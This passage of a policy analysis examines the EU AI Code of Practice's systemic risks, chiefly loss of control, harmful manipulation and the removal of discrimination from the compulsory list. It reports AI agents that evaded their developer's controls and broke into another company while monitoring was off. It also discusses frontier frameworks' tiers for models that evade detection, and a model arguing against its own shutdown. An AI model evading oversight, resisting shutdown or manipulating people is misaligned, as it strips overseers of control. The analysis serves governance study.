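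The Code may not apply directly to the model that was mainly responsible, because OpenAI built it for internal research and didn't intend to release it. But agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI did release, also took part. The Code requires providers to consider incidents involving similar models when they identify risks. Its rules on reporting serious incidents don't depend on which of the two risks an incident falls under.

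### The providers' levels for loss of control

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is a public summary of how the company follows the Code. It defines loss of control partly in the Code's words and adds "evading the controls of a model developer or user". The July incident fits this addition whether or not the AI could be shut down. The definition also covers autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, so it includes some of the harms that the Code omits.

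The framework has three tiers, most of which OpenAI calls exploratory. A Tier 1 model can complete complex tasks but falls short of human experts, and it deceives only in narrow situations when strongly prompted. A Tier 2 model performs roughly at expert level and can reliably avoid detection, even when someone monitors its reasoning. A Tier 3 model is better than the best experts at most complex projects, and monitoring can no longer rule out that it is evading human control.

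Capability thresholds like these tiers can miss a dangerous model. The agents that broke into another company in July wrote openly about what they were doing, and OpenAI later found that its monitoring software was very good at spotting it. They went undetected because the monitoring wasn't running. On this evidence, the models hadn't shown the ability to avoid detection, which is part of the Tier 2 threshold.

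Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) combines capabilities and propensities in a different way. It sets a capability level for stealth and situational awareness, roughly a model's ability to act unnoticed and understand its own circumstances. If a model reaches this level, Google has to look more closely, but it can still accept the risk if its safeguards are good enough or if it judges the model "very unlikely" to have the propensities needed for serious harm. Models A and B would both reach this level, but Google could release A and hold back B because of their different propensities.

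This is a sensible solution to the problem of equally capable models, but it depends on how well Google can judge a propensity that a model might hide. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with little external accountability. The decision on propensities is also required only before external release and high-risk internal use, so an ordinary test during development might not trigger it.

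### What counts as harmful manipulation?

Under the Code, harmful manipulation is the risk that a model enables the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs". This distortion targets large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

"Strategic" suggests a plan to achieve something. If a chatbot mistakenly tells thousands of voters the wrong date for an election, their beliefs are false, but nobody has distorted them strategically. If a political party sets up the chatbot to give the wrong date to its opponents' supporters, the distortion is strategic.

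"Distortion" is harder to apply. Suppose a health ministry uses a chatbot to persuade millions of people to get vaccinated, and everything the chatbot writes is true. The ministry has a strategy, a large population and a persuasive model, but most people wouldn't call the result a distortion. The Code has no test for telling this campaign from a harmful one. A provider could ask whether the model deceives people, hides its purpose or prevents them from thinking a question through. It would still have to decide whether a campaign distorts beliefs if it uses only true facts but leaves out all the inconvenient ones.

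Manipulating a large population can do a lot of damage even if the effect on each person is small, for instance in a close election. A single conversation may be enough if the target is a high-stakes decision-maker, such as a defence minister or a central bank governor. The Code doesn't specify how large a population must be or whose decisions count. An employee who decides whether to shut down a dangerous model could also qualify. If the model tried to talk that employee out of a shutdown, the case would involve both harmful manipulation and loss of control.

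The definition emphasizes long conversations and influence that people are unaware of or can't reasonably detect. Hidden influence is not a requirement, because the text introduces it with "particularly". A chatbot clearly labelled as AI can therefore still pose this risk. Its users may not know that a lobby group chose its arguments, or that half of its figures are wrong.

Many serious harms to individuals fall outside the definition of harmful manipulation. A companion chatbot that encourages a lonely teenager to hurt himself targets neither a large population nor a high-stakes decision-maker. The same is true of a fraudster who uses a model to win a widow's trust and take her savings. If a gang runs the same scheme on millions of people, the scheme arguably falls within the definition, since it uses deception to change the behaviour of a large population. A provider could still include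 the companion chatbot in its own list of candidate risks, under public mental health.

### The difference from the ban in Article 5

Article 5 of the Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The article also bans systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or their social or economic situation.

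The AI Act's ban on manipulation can protect a single person, while the Code's harmful manipulation risk concerns manipulation at scale or with high stakes. The Code also covers changes in belief, even if nobody has acted on them.

| Case | Harmful manipulation under the Code? | Banned by Article 5? |
|---|---|---|
| An app deceives one widow into giving away her savings | No, because she is neither a large population nor a high-stakes decision-maker | Probably |
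| Covert chatbots change the political views of millions of voters | Yes | Only if they also impair informed decisions and are likely to cause significant harm |
| Testers find that a new model is extremely persuasive | Yes, as a risk that the provider must assess | No, because a model's ability alone is not a banned practice |

A company may not sell or use a system that falls under the ban, but a provider may still release a model that could be used for mass manipulation if it finds the remaining risk acceptable.

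### AI against expert persuaders

The best evidence on how persuasive current models are comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated how far they agreed with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it in a text chat with a human or an AI model without being told which, then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The control group chatted with an AI model about something unrelated to politics.

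To find strong human opponents for AI, the researchers held a tournament with 1,154 members of the public and invited roughly the best tenth to compete. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who voted on which proposals to argue for and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The best performers could win up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Their effect compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
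|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

Among people who had opposed a proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to the different groups of humans. Forty-three of the debaters returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. This narrowed the gap, but AI still led by 4.1 points.

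The AI models wrote an average of 294 words per message, almost instantly, while the debaters needed about 95 seconds for 54 words. When the researchers limited the models to human speed and length, the models did only as well as the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods, since the share of false claims had almost no connection with whether they felt that their partner had made things up. This comes close to the influence that the Code says people "cannot reasonably detect".

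In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Professional fundraisers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

### What the study doesn't show about populations

These results support the claim that models can significantly enhance someone's ability to persuade, although they don't settle whether this is specific to the most advanced models. Even the slowed-down AI matched elite debaters, and a campaign could run thousands of copies of it at once. But the experiments measured persuasion within a conversation, not the effects on populations that the Code covers.

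The participants were paid to talk, whereas outside a study, most people would ignore a stranger who wanted to discuss policy for 14 minutes. Suppose a campaign contacts a million voters and 5 percent of them have the full conversation. If it moves each of those 50,000 people by 12.9 points, the average shift across the million is only about 0.65 points. A rival campaign with its own AI might cancel out some of that.

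Most of the effect also disappeared. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again, typically ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who replied, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. In the example with a million voters, the average change would then be about 0.1 points. The effect on donations was undetectable after four and a half months. However, a campaign could time its conversations for the week before an election, and people who talk to a chatbot every day might be influenced repeatedly, which the study didn't test.

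The study provides even less evidence about high-stakes decision-makers. Its participants were members of the public who had little to lose by changing their minds, while a minister has advisers and opponents who will challenge a bad argument. AI's lead over humans was somewhat smaller among participants who already knew more about the issue (5.4 points, compared with 7.0 among those who knew less). This might mean that experts are harder to influence, but well-informed members of the public are not in the same position as ministers.

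### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind treat persuasion

OpenAI's public framework has no tiers for harmful manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to this risk exploratory and doesn't yet estimate the risk's probability and severity, though it does for the other three specified risks. It argues that monitoring after release is often a better way to deal with influence operations than testing a model beforehand.

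This is partly right, since a test before release can't reveal that 5,000 accounts are spreading the same story, while monitoring might. But that is a reason to monitor as well as test. Hackenburg and colleagues show that researchers can measure persuasion under controlled conditions, and the Code requires an estimate and capability tiers for every specified risk, with no exception for new fields. OpenAI's public framework doesn't meet these requirements for harmful manipulation, though the full version, which the AI Office receives, may contain more.

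Google DeepMind has had a threshold for harmful manipulation since September 2025. Axios quotes the original wording, which covers models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts". In March 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) still described this threshold as exploratory. Its researchers measure how well a model manipulates people separately from how likely it is to try. Their experiments compare models explicitly told to steer people, models without such instructions, and a group that uses no AI.

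The April 2026 version of the framework keeps harmful manipulation among the misuse risks, which Google DeepMind defines as threat actors using a model to cause harm. A model that manipulates people on its own initiative would therefore have to come under the part on misalignment. For misuse, Google also considers other public models, and if they are similarly capable and have few safeguards, it regards the additional risk from releasing its own model as probably low. This marginal-risk comparison has the same weakness here as it does for weapons when rival models are equally capable.

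## Why are discrimination and other fundamental rights risks not on the specified list?

Large-scale discrimination was on the compulsory list in the first two drafts of the Code. The drafters removed it in March 2025, when they limited the list to risks they considered specific to high-impact capabilities. They also thought other laws dealt with such harms better. Civil society groups and the politicians who had negotiated the AI Act protested. The final text of July 2025 partly reversed this by requiring signatories to consider fundamental rights when they search for systemic risks, but discrimination is still not a specified risk.

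### From six compulsory risks to four

The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), written by independent experts and released that November, listed six compulsory risks: cyber offence, CBRN risks, loss of control, the automation of AI research, persuasion and manipulation, and large-scale discrimination. Signatories could choose to add others, such as large-scale privacy infringements. The drafters also asked for comments on how to deal with AI-generated child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images.

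In the table, "to be considered" means that a signatory had to look at the risk but could conclude that it wasn't systemic.

| Risk | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 (final) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| CBRN | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Manipulation | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
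| Loss of control | Compulsory | Compulsory, as "loss of human oversight" | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Automated AI research | Compulsory | Part of loss of human oversight | Part of loss of control | Part of loss of control |
| Discrimination | Compulsory | Compulsory | Conditional | To be considered |
| Privacy | Optional | To be considered | Conditional | To be considered |
| Child abuse material and intimate images | Open question | To be considered | Conditional | To be considered |

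At first, critics of the discrimination entry wanted to make it broader. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, objected to the words "large-scale" and "illegal" in the November draft (CDT, 2024). It feared that providers would neglect discrimination against small minorities. For example, a model that treats 30 percent of a community of 20,000 unfairly harms 6,000 people, while one that treats 1 percent of 50 million people unfairly harms 500,000, although the small community is much worse off. CDT also pointed out that it was unclear how anti-discrimination law applies to these models, so providers would have trouble deciding what is illegal.

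The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (December 2024) kept both words. The new entry covered "model propensities" that cause large-scale illegal discrimination, for instance when many organisations use a model for high-stakes decisions or build it into products that inherit its bias. It excluded intentional misuse, so it would apply if thousands of landlords used a tool that rejected foreigners without anyone intending it, but not if a landlord told a model to reject all foreign applicants.

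The December draft also listed risks that signatories "commit to considering", including privacy infringements and surveillance. Filodiritto's *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis* found it unclear what this phrase required, compared with the commitment to "treating" the compulsory risks as systemic. It also doubted that providers should be the ones to judge whether something threatens fundamental rights.

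In a note in the same draft, the AI Office suggested that the list might belong in its own guidelines rather than in the Code, because the definition of systemic risk applies to every provider, including those that don't sign the Code. The guidelines of July 2025 contain no such list, so the only official list of compulsory risks is in the Code, which is voluntary.

On 11 March 2025, the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) removed discrimination from the compulsory risks and listed it with privacy, child sexual abuse material and intimate images in an appendix of "other types of risks for potential consideration". A signatory had to select one of these only if it could reasonably foresee that its model would pose the risk and if the risk was specific to the model's high-impact capabilities.

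A signatory that found both conditions met had to select the risk, so the many critics who called selection voluntary were slightly overstating. But the signatory judged both conditions itself, and it had to consult the appendix only "as appropriate".

The December draft required signatories to define an unacceptable level for every systemic risk they identified. The March draft required this only for the four compulsory risks, so a provider that selected discrimination could assess it without setting a level at which it would withhold the model.

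One aspect of discrimination stayed on the compulsory list. The March entry on harmful manipulation included the "exploitation of people based on protected characteristics", such as ethnicity or religion. This would cover a campaign that uses a model to deceive members of one religion, but not a model that gives them worse credit scores, because the scoring doesn't manipulate them.

### The criteria behind the list

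The drafters published the December list with the considerations they had used to choose the risks. Some of these came from Article 3(65), including the requirement that a risk be specific to high-impact capabilities, yet the list included discrimination. By March the same experts had excluded it, although the Act's definition hadn't changed. This suggests that the definition's wording permits both results.

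The drafters also asked practical questions about whether major international frameworks recognised the risk, whether model providers could assess it, and whether anyone had already shown how. Discrimination meets these criteria well. Researchers can give a model two job applications that differ only in the applicant's name and compare the results, whereas nobody can run a realistic test of whether humans would permanently lose control of a model.

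The drafters removed the practical considerations in March, explaining that these might change over time and depend on each signatory's circumstances. This left the link to advanced capabilities, a significant impact, and four characteristics: harm that happens fast, sets off further harm, is hard to reverse, or comes from a few people or events. These four fit a pandemic or a cyber-attack very well, but they fit discrimination less well, even when the total harm is enormous, because discrimination usually builds up through millions of ordinary decisions, each of which someone could in principle correct.

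### A longer list from the academic literature

While the drafters were working on the Code, *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) compiled a list differently, by searching the academic literature. It selected 86 papers from an initial 1,781 documents and derived from them 13 categories of systemic risk and 50 sources of those risks.

Five of the categories correspond at least partly to the Code's specified risks. Control matches loss of control, warfare includes CBRN weapons, security includes cyber threats, and information and democracy overlap with harmful manipulation. Another six appear in some form among the types and examples in the final Code's Appendix 1.1: discrimination, fundamental rights, the economy, the environment, harms to non-humans and the concentration of power. Providers therefore have to consider these six but may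 leave them out of the full assessment.

The remaining categories are governance and irreversible change. Uuk and colleagues count governments' failure to keep up with AI as a separate systemic risk, but the Code doesn't. Irreversible change means lasting damage to social structures, culture and human relationships. The Code treats irreversibility as a characteristic that makes other risks worse.

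The taxonomy is longer mainly because Uuk and colleagues understood systemic risks as large-scale threats to entire societies or economies, and included risks that smaller models also pose. Their results therefore show how much the specificity condition removes from what researchers call systemic risk. They can't show that the drafters misapplied Article 3(65). A review of this kind also records which dangers academics write about, and these may not be the most probable or severe ones.

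### The drafters' case

In the March draft, the drafters described the risks they had removed as serious but "better addressed" by other laws. Their legal argument starts from the wording of Article 3(65), which makes the link to high-impact capabilities a condition for every systemic risk. If a mention of fundamental rights were enough, the words about capabilities would have no function. A recital can't remove a condition from an article, so the mention of bias and privacy in Recital 110 doesn't change this.

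This reading also fits the purpose of the stricter class. Its duties bind only the providers of the most advanced models, which makes sense for dangers that only those models pose. If only the most advanced models could help someone build a biological weapon, duties on their providers could prevent that harm altogether. But if a smaller model discriminates just as much, strict duties on a few large providers may lead employers to switch to it, which would leave job applicants no better off.

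The drafters could add that a model provider often doesn't know enough to assess the risk of discrimination. Whether a model treats job applicants fairly depends on the job, the instructions, the data the employer supplies and whether a human checks the result. An employer or the maker of a recruitment tool knows these things, but the model provider may not know that the model is being used for recruitment.

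Another concern is the number of models covered. The Chairs and Vice-Chairs had written the chapter for a handful of companies, but their closing statement, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, refers to estimates that hundreds of models will exceed the compute threshold within a few years. Applying a broad list of risks to that many models would turn a regime for exceptional dangers into general product regulation and produce far more reports than the AI Office could read.

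The argument about switching is convincing only if employers would switch. A leading provider may have a much larger market share than its weaker rivals, and its customers may not want to switch to a worse model. In that case, reducing bias in one popular model would help many people even though other models have the same flaw.

### The case for keeping rights on the list

A week after the March draft, CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) set out the most detailed objections. It criticises the drafters for applying two filters, since a model must first qualify for the stricter class, and each risk to fundamental rights must then be specific to the capabilities that qualified the model. CDT considers the second filter unnecessary because these models are likely to underlie a wide range of applications and will amplify existing risks through their scale.

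CDT also points out that the Act requires providers to report serious incidents, including infringements of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. Under Article 41, the Commission may write its own specifications if it thinks a technical standard neglects fundamental rights. CDT finds it odd that the Commission could reject a standard for this reason while accepting a Code with the same gap.

These passages show that the legislators cared about fundamental rights in the rules for models, but the condition in Article 3(65) still applies. A duty to report an infringement after it has happened is compatible with a narrower duty to assess risks beforehand. CDT's point about standards is harder to answer, because harmonised standards are supposed to replace the Code eventually, and a company might then face stricter expectations on rights than under the Code.

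The Act's negotiators wrote to the Commission on 25 March 2025. The signatories included members of the European Parliament and, according to *AI model providers see EU legislators raise 'great concern'* (Bertuzzi, 2025), the minister who had negotiated the law. They argued that the hierarchy of systemic risks contradicted the Act. In the *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*, they wrote that voluntary assessment of rights risks "was never the intention of the trilogue agreement", the deal between Parliament, member states and the Commission. Kim van Sparrentak, one of the negotiators, complained of a "complex maze of additional narrowing criteria", according to *MEPs warn Brussels on watering down AI risk regulations* (Dutch News, 2025).

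The negotiators know what they meant to agree on, but a court would start with the text of the Act. A letter written after a law has passed is weak evidence of what the legislature as a whole intended. The specificity condition is in the Act, although the Code's drafters chose to interpret it strictly.

The letter also gave a more practical warning: according to Fortune (2025), the negotiators feared that AI companies that "adopt more extreme political positions" could distort European elections if these tests became voluntary. This overlooks that the March draft kept harmful manipulation on the list of risks that providers had to assess. That entry applied regardless of the provider's intent, so it could have covered a company that deliberately built a persuasive political slant into its chatbot. It would not have covered a slant that only left out some opinions, unless this amounted to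 manipulation and caused significant harm on a large scale.

The 5Rights Foundation, the Ada Lovelace Institute, CDT's European office and 13 other organisations and individuals joined the protest with *Civil society's urgent warning*, a letter that responds to three arguments for the March draft.

One argument for leaving these risks off the list was that the Code should be easy to follow and build on safety frameworks that many companies already use. The signatories reply that only one of the industry frameworks cited by the drafters seriously addresses human rights and child abuse material, and that Meta's and Google's leave out bias and discrimination. This is a good objection, because a list that copies existing practice is easy to sign but changes little in the areas where companies have done the least.

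Another argument was that rights risks arise when someone builds a system, so the builder should deal with them. The signatories answer that these risks also depend on how providers train and fine-tune their models, and that the Act requires model providers to assess systemic risks regardless of what others must do. Both claims are plausible, but the second assumes that rights risks are systemic.

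The signatories' argument about the definition relies on Article 51, which allows a model into the stricter class because of its impact alone. That article classifies models and doesn't define risks, so it can't settle the dispute directly. Still, the drafters' reading doesn't adequately account for a model that is in the class only because of its reach. Such models will be rare in the class as long as the Commission doesn't designate them.

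Discrimination was the only rights risk removed from the compulsory list, as Tech Policy Press also noted at the time. The protesters overstated the change when they described child sexual abuse material and intimate images as downgraded to voluntary measures, since neither had ever been compulsory. In December, signatories only had to consider them, as with privacy.

Some critics suspected political motives. Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators, told Fortune that the political climate might have contributed to the weaker text. The civil society letter expressed fear that the Chairs were under "huge pressure" to attract signatories. American criticism of EU technology laws was growing at the time, which makes this plausible but isn't evidence that pressure caused the change. Even if the drafters had a political motive, their interpretation could still be correct.

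### Hugging Face's objection to the four risks

Hugging Face's *EU AI Act*, its comments on the March draft, criticizes the list on different grounds, arguing that there is no scientific consensus on how to demonstrate due diligence for some of the compulsory risks. Hugging Face says large companies whose development is secretive can produce results that seem related to these risks, while smaller and open developers, which depend on collaboration and established science, can't. It also calls loss of control "closer to a science-fiction scenario" than to a plausible hazard.

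If this is right, the change from the December draft to the March draft made things worse for small developers. It removed a risk for which public tests exist and kept one that can only be assessed through expensive experiments, for which there are no agreed methods. A university group can check a model for bias in an afternoon, but it can't easily simulate a company and watch thousands of AI agents for signs that they are evading control.

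The March draft partly addressed this objection. Its principles called for simplified compliance for small and medium-sized companies, and it assumed that only a few providers would be in the stricter class. A developer that adapted an existing model could also reuse the original provider's risk analysis if the new model was no more dangerous. The draft treated fully open-source models as transparent enough for this purpose, which would have helped the open developers Hugging Face had in mind.

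The objection would matter more if the number of models above the threshold grew as fast as the Chairs expect, because some providers might then be small companies without a team for biological risks. But uncertain test methods are a reason to develop better ones and allow wide safety margins, not evidence that a risk is small.

Later events have weakened the claim about science fiction. In July 2026, OpenAI partially lost control of its agents, which led to a break-in at Hugging Face itself.

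### What the final text restored

In July 2025, the drafters strengthened the treatment of fundamental rights by making them one of the five types of risk from which signatories must compile their candidate risks. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) describes this as part of a structured process that applies to major decisions such as the release of a new model. The drafters removed the words "as appropriate" and "potential consideration", so a provider that never considers discrimination fails to follow the Code.

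This roughly restores the position of December 2024 for privacy and intimate images, but not for discrimination, because the provider can still decide after its analysis that the risk isn't specific to high-impact capabilities. According to Agence Europe's *AI Code of Practice*, Benifei and his colleague Michael McNamara welcomed the result as a "compromise" and a first level of protection, but worried about its implementation.

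Providers must also define tiers for the specified risks in terms of capabilities, which suits discrimination badly because a more capable model doesn't necessarily discriminate more. Two models with the same reasoning and language scores can treat the same applicants very differently. The December draft let providers define tiers by expected harm or by how people use the model, without referring to capabilities, so the difficulty comes from how the drafters later designed the tiers.

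### Three readings of "specific to"

The dispute depends largely on the words "specific to" in Article 3(65). Hacker and colleagues distinguish three readings. A risk may be specific to high-impact capabilities because it exists only in the most advanced models, because their capabilities cause it, or because it grows as models become more capable.

Suppose an older model unfairly rejects 40 out of every 1,000 job applicants who write in a certain dialect, and the newest model rejects 50 because it is better at recognising the dialect. If a risk must exist only at the frontier to be specific to high-impact capabilities, this one isn't, because the older model discriminates too. If the risk only has to grow with capabilities, it is specific, because the newest model rejects more applicants. On the causal reading, only the 10 additional rejections count, because the newest model's capabilities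 caused them.

Ten additional unfair rejections per thousand applications could be a systemic risk, because a small difference between models can have a large impact when the model is popular. If employers use the newest model for 10 million such applications, it adds 100,000 unfair rejections.

CBRN risk only partly meets the strictest reading. People made chemical and biological weapons long before AI, and models from 2025 already scored well on written tests of scientific knowledge. Only some kinds of help, such as solving a laboratory problem that no older model can solve, are unique to frontier models. CBRN risk fits the causal reading better, since an attacker would want a model for its scientific knowledge and reasoning. The evidence is weaker than this argument, however, because the biology trial with novices found no clear benefit and didn't compare stronger models with weaker ones.

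**Harmful manipulation** clearly doesn't exist only at the frontier, because political campaigns manipulated voters without any AI. It is uncertain whether frontier capabilities cause much of the risk. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI's lead over coached debaters depended on writing fast and at length, which older models can also do. Better models probably still argue better, so the risk would qualify under the reading based on growth.

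**Discrimination** fails the strictest reading, since simple scoring programs discriminate too. On the causal reading, the answer depends on the case. If a model favours men for technical jobs because it learned to from its training text, the bias has little to do with advanced capabilities, and a better model might even be fairer. But CDT cites research on language models' prejudice against African American English, a dialect spoken by many Black Americans. Larger models understood the dialect better, but increasing model size could also increase prejudice against its speakers. A model has to recognise a dialect before it can penalise people for using it, so a capability plausibly contributes to the harm here.

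This is limited evidence against the claim that discrimination never stems from advanced capabilities. It concerns one dialect in the United States, and a model can be larger than its predecessors without being among the most advanced on the market. It doesn't show that discrimination in general increases with capability.

**Privacy** includes at least two risks. One is that a model may repeat a person's address from its training text, which older models can also do. This risk may grow with model size, since a larger model can probably store more text, but better training can reduce it. The other is that someone could use a model to identify an anonymous blogger by combining thousands of small clues from the internet. This requires skill at searching and reasoning, so advanced capabilities can create the risk directly. The same ability could let a government search for critics on a scale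 that would otherwise take thousands of officers.

| Risk | Exists only at the frontier? | Do frontier capabilities cause it? | Does it grow with capability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Only some kinds of help | Yes in principle, though the trial data are uncertain | Probably |
| Harmful manipulation | No | Partly | Probably |
| Discrimination | No | In some cases | In some cases |
| Privacy | Not for leaks, possibly for some surveillance | Not mainly for leaks, yes for some surveillance | Probably |

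None of the readings produces the Code's list. The strictest reading would remove harmful manipulation and much of CBRN risk. It would also make the list unstable, because a risk would drop off as soon as weaker models could do the same, which can take only months in cyber tasks.

If a risk counted as specific whenever it grew with capability, far too many risks would qualify, including privacy risks and ordinary fraud. This reading also conflicts with the final Code, which treats specificity as an essential characteristic and growth with capabilities as a contributing one. The Code wouldn't need both if growth were enough to make a risk specific.

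The causal reading comes closest to explaining the list and is the most sensible interpretation of the Act. It gives the words "specific to" a meaning without requiring a risk to be completely new. It supports including CBRN risk, and also cyber offence, since GPT-6 Astra completed an attack simulation that the previous model never did. Loss of control fits too, because a model needs considerable skill to escape human supervision. But the causal reading doesn't clearly justify listing manipulation over advanced surveillance, and it could also cover some forms of discrimination.

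To get from this reading to exactly four risks, the drafters also had to set priorities. They favoured dangers that could cause sudden, extreme harm and that other laws covered less well. This is a reasonable way to choose which risks every provider must examine first, because a successful biological attack could kill more people than any biased recruitment tool and so deserves attention even if the evidence for its probability is weak. But it is a policy choice that Article 3(65) doesn't require. The drafters could have kept a narrower entry on discrimination, limited to cases where advanced capabilities contribute to the bias, without contradicting the definition.

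### Do other EU laws already cover these harms?

The March draft named four laws as better suited to the risks it had removed from the list: other parts of the AI Act, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act. Hacking and making biological weapons are also illegal, yet those risks are on the list, so the existence of other laws is not enough to justify the removal. A better argument is that an employer who discriminates can be identified and held legally responsible, whereas a terrorist won't comply with a duty to assess risks. The model provider may therefore be the last party willing to prevent harm from weapons.

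CDT replies that each of these laws leaves a gap. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply to a tool that ranks job applicants, but not to every product that contains a powerful model. For example, a general chatbot that suggests lower salary requests to women than to men may not count as high-risk.

Even when a system is high-risk, its provider's duties may not correct bias that comes from the underlying model. Article 9 requires the system's provider to manage only risks it can reasonably reduce through the system's design or by supplying technical information. A company that builds a recruitment tool on someone else's model can hide applicants' names from the model, but it can't easily hide a dialect that runs through a whole application letter. It could test the tool and choose another model if the results were biased. To correct the bias in the model itself, it would need help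 from the model's provider, which doesn't have to tell the company how it checked the training data for bias.

The Act also requires public authorities and certain private bodies to assess how a high-risk system would affect fundamental rights before they use it. CDT notes that the vast majority of private companies are exempt.

The GDPR protects personal data, including data in a model's training text, but CDT says it is still unclear how the law applies to finished models. In 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, decided that authorities must judge case by case whether a model is anonymous and therefore not covered by the GDPR. CDT wanted the Code to turn the Board's suggestions into common practice for all large providers.

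The Digital Services Act requires only online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess risks to fundamental rights. Selling model access to banks and employers doesn't make a company such a platform. The Digital Markets Act applies to designated "gatekeepers", very large firms that control access to digital markets, and doesn't require them to assess risks to fundamental rights.

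CDT's reply shows that these laws don't fully replace an assessment of the model. But legislators may have left some gaps on purpose, so it doesn't follow that the Code must fill them all. Rules for the companies that make and use the tools are still the more natural solution to ordinary discrimination in recruitment or lending, provided those rules apply.

Since CDT wrote its analysis, the Digital Omnibus has postponed the AI Act's main rules for high-risk systems. Until those rules apply, the part of the Act that the drafters relied on most directly does little for a job applicant rejected by a recruitment tool. Equality law still forbids discrimination, but the applicant has to find out that it happened.

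## How does the definition compare with other legal definitions of large-scale risk?

The AI Act limits systemic risk to dangers specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. EU financial law defines it as the risk of disruption to the financial system, and the Digital Services Act (DSA) defines it by harms connected with very large online platforms. California's Senate Bill 53, a law on advanced AI models, uses the term "catastrophic risk" and defines it by the number of deaths and the amount of damage.

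| Law | What makes a risk count | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | A link to the most advanced capabilities, an impact on the Union market, and the ability to spread along the value chain | The model's provider |
| EU financial law | Possible disruption of the financial system, with serious consequences for the economy and the internal market | A public board |
| Digital Services Act | Harm in one of four broad categories, from a service with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | The service's provider, with yearly outside audits |
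| California's SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident | The model's developer |

### Disruption of the financial system

*Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010) defines systemic risk as "a risk of disruption in the financial system" that could have serious consequences for the economy and the internal market. Under the current wording, which dates from 2019, the economic damage may be limited to one member state.

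A bank can fail without disrupting the system if its owners bear the loss and other banks carry on lending. But several careful banks can cause a crisis together. Suppose ten banks hold the same kind of bond, and each has checked that it could sell its own bonds quickly in an emergency if the others weren't selling too. If all ten need cash in the same week, their sales push the price down, which causes new losses and forces them to sell even more.

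The regulation makes the European Systemic Risk Board responsible for finding such risks. The president of the European Central Bank chairs the board, the governors of the national central banks vote on it, and no member may hold a position in the financial industry. The board collects data from across the financial system, ranks the risks, and issues warnings and recommendations.

The AI Act covers some dangers that this definition would miss, such as a deadly attack that leaves the financial system intact. But it deals poorly with the problem of the ten banks. If ten ordinary AI models fail in the same way, the danger isn't specific to the most advanced capabilities, and the Act leaves regular risk assessment to the providers of individual models.

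### Platforms with 45 million users

Under Article 33 of the DSA, the strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. According to the European Board for Digital Services' *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026), the services with the widest reach have the most potential to affect their users.

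Article 34 lists four categories of systemic risk: illegal content; harm to fundamental rights; harm to civic discourse, elections and public security; and harm connected with gender-based violence, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being. Providers must assess these risks every year and before they introduce a feature likely to have a critical impact on them. They must also publish the results, though they may remove confidential information.

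The DSA's user count is easier to apply than the AI Act's comparison with the most advanced models. The Commission also ends a designation under the DSA if the platform's number of users stays below the threshold for a year. The AI Act has no such rule for a model that is no longer among the most advanced but remains above the compute threshold. Hacker and colleagues regard the DSA as more future-proof because an old platform keeps its duties as long as it keeps its users.

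The AI Act's advantage is that it can cover a dangerous model with few users. If a model could guide someone through making a new pathogen, it would matter little whether it had 45 million users or 4,000. But the Act does not reliably cover popular models with modest capabilities, which stay outside the class unless the Commission designates them.

The AI Act and the Digital Services Act (DSA) may differ less than their wording suggests. In *Charting systemic risk management as a regulatory paradigm in EU digital legislation*, Palumbo (2026) argues that the words "society as a whole" make the AI Act's list of protected interests almost as open as the DSA's. He also doubts that the AI Act's reference to the Union market narrows the list much. The legislators based both laws on the EU's power to regulate the internal market, and a large enough harm to society will usually affect that market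 indirectly.

This is a good argument against reading the market condition strictly, but it doesn't remove the condition on capabilities. A platform has to assess discrimination on its service even if every smaller platform has the same problem. If every smaller model had the same problem, a model provider could conclude that the risk isn't specific to advanced capabilities and leave it out of its assessment.

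### Fifty deaths or a billion dollars

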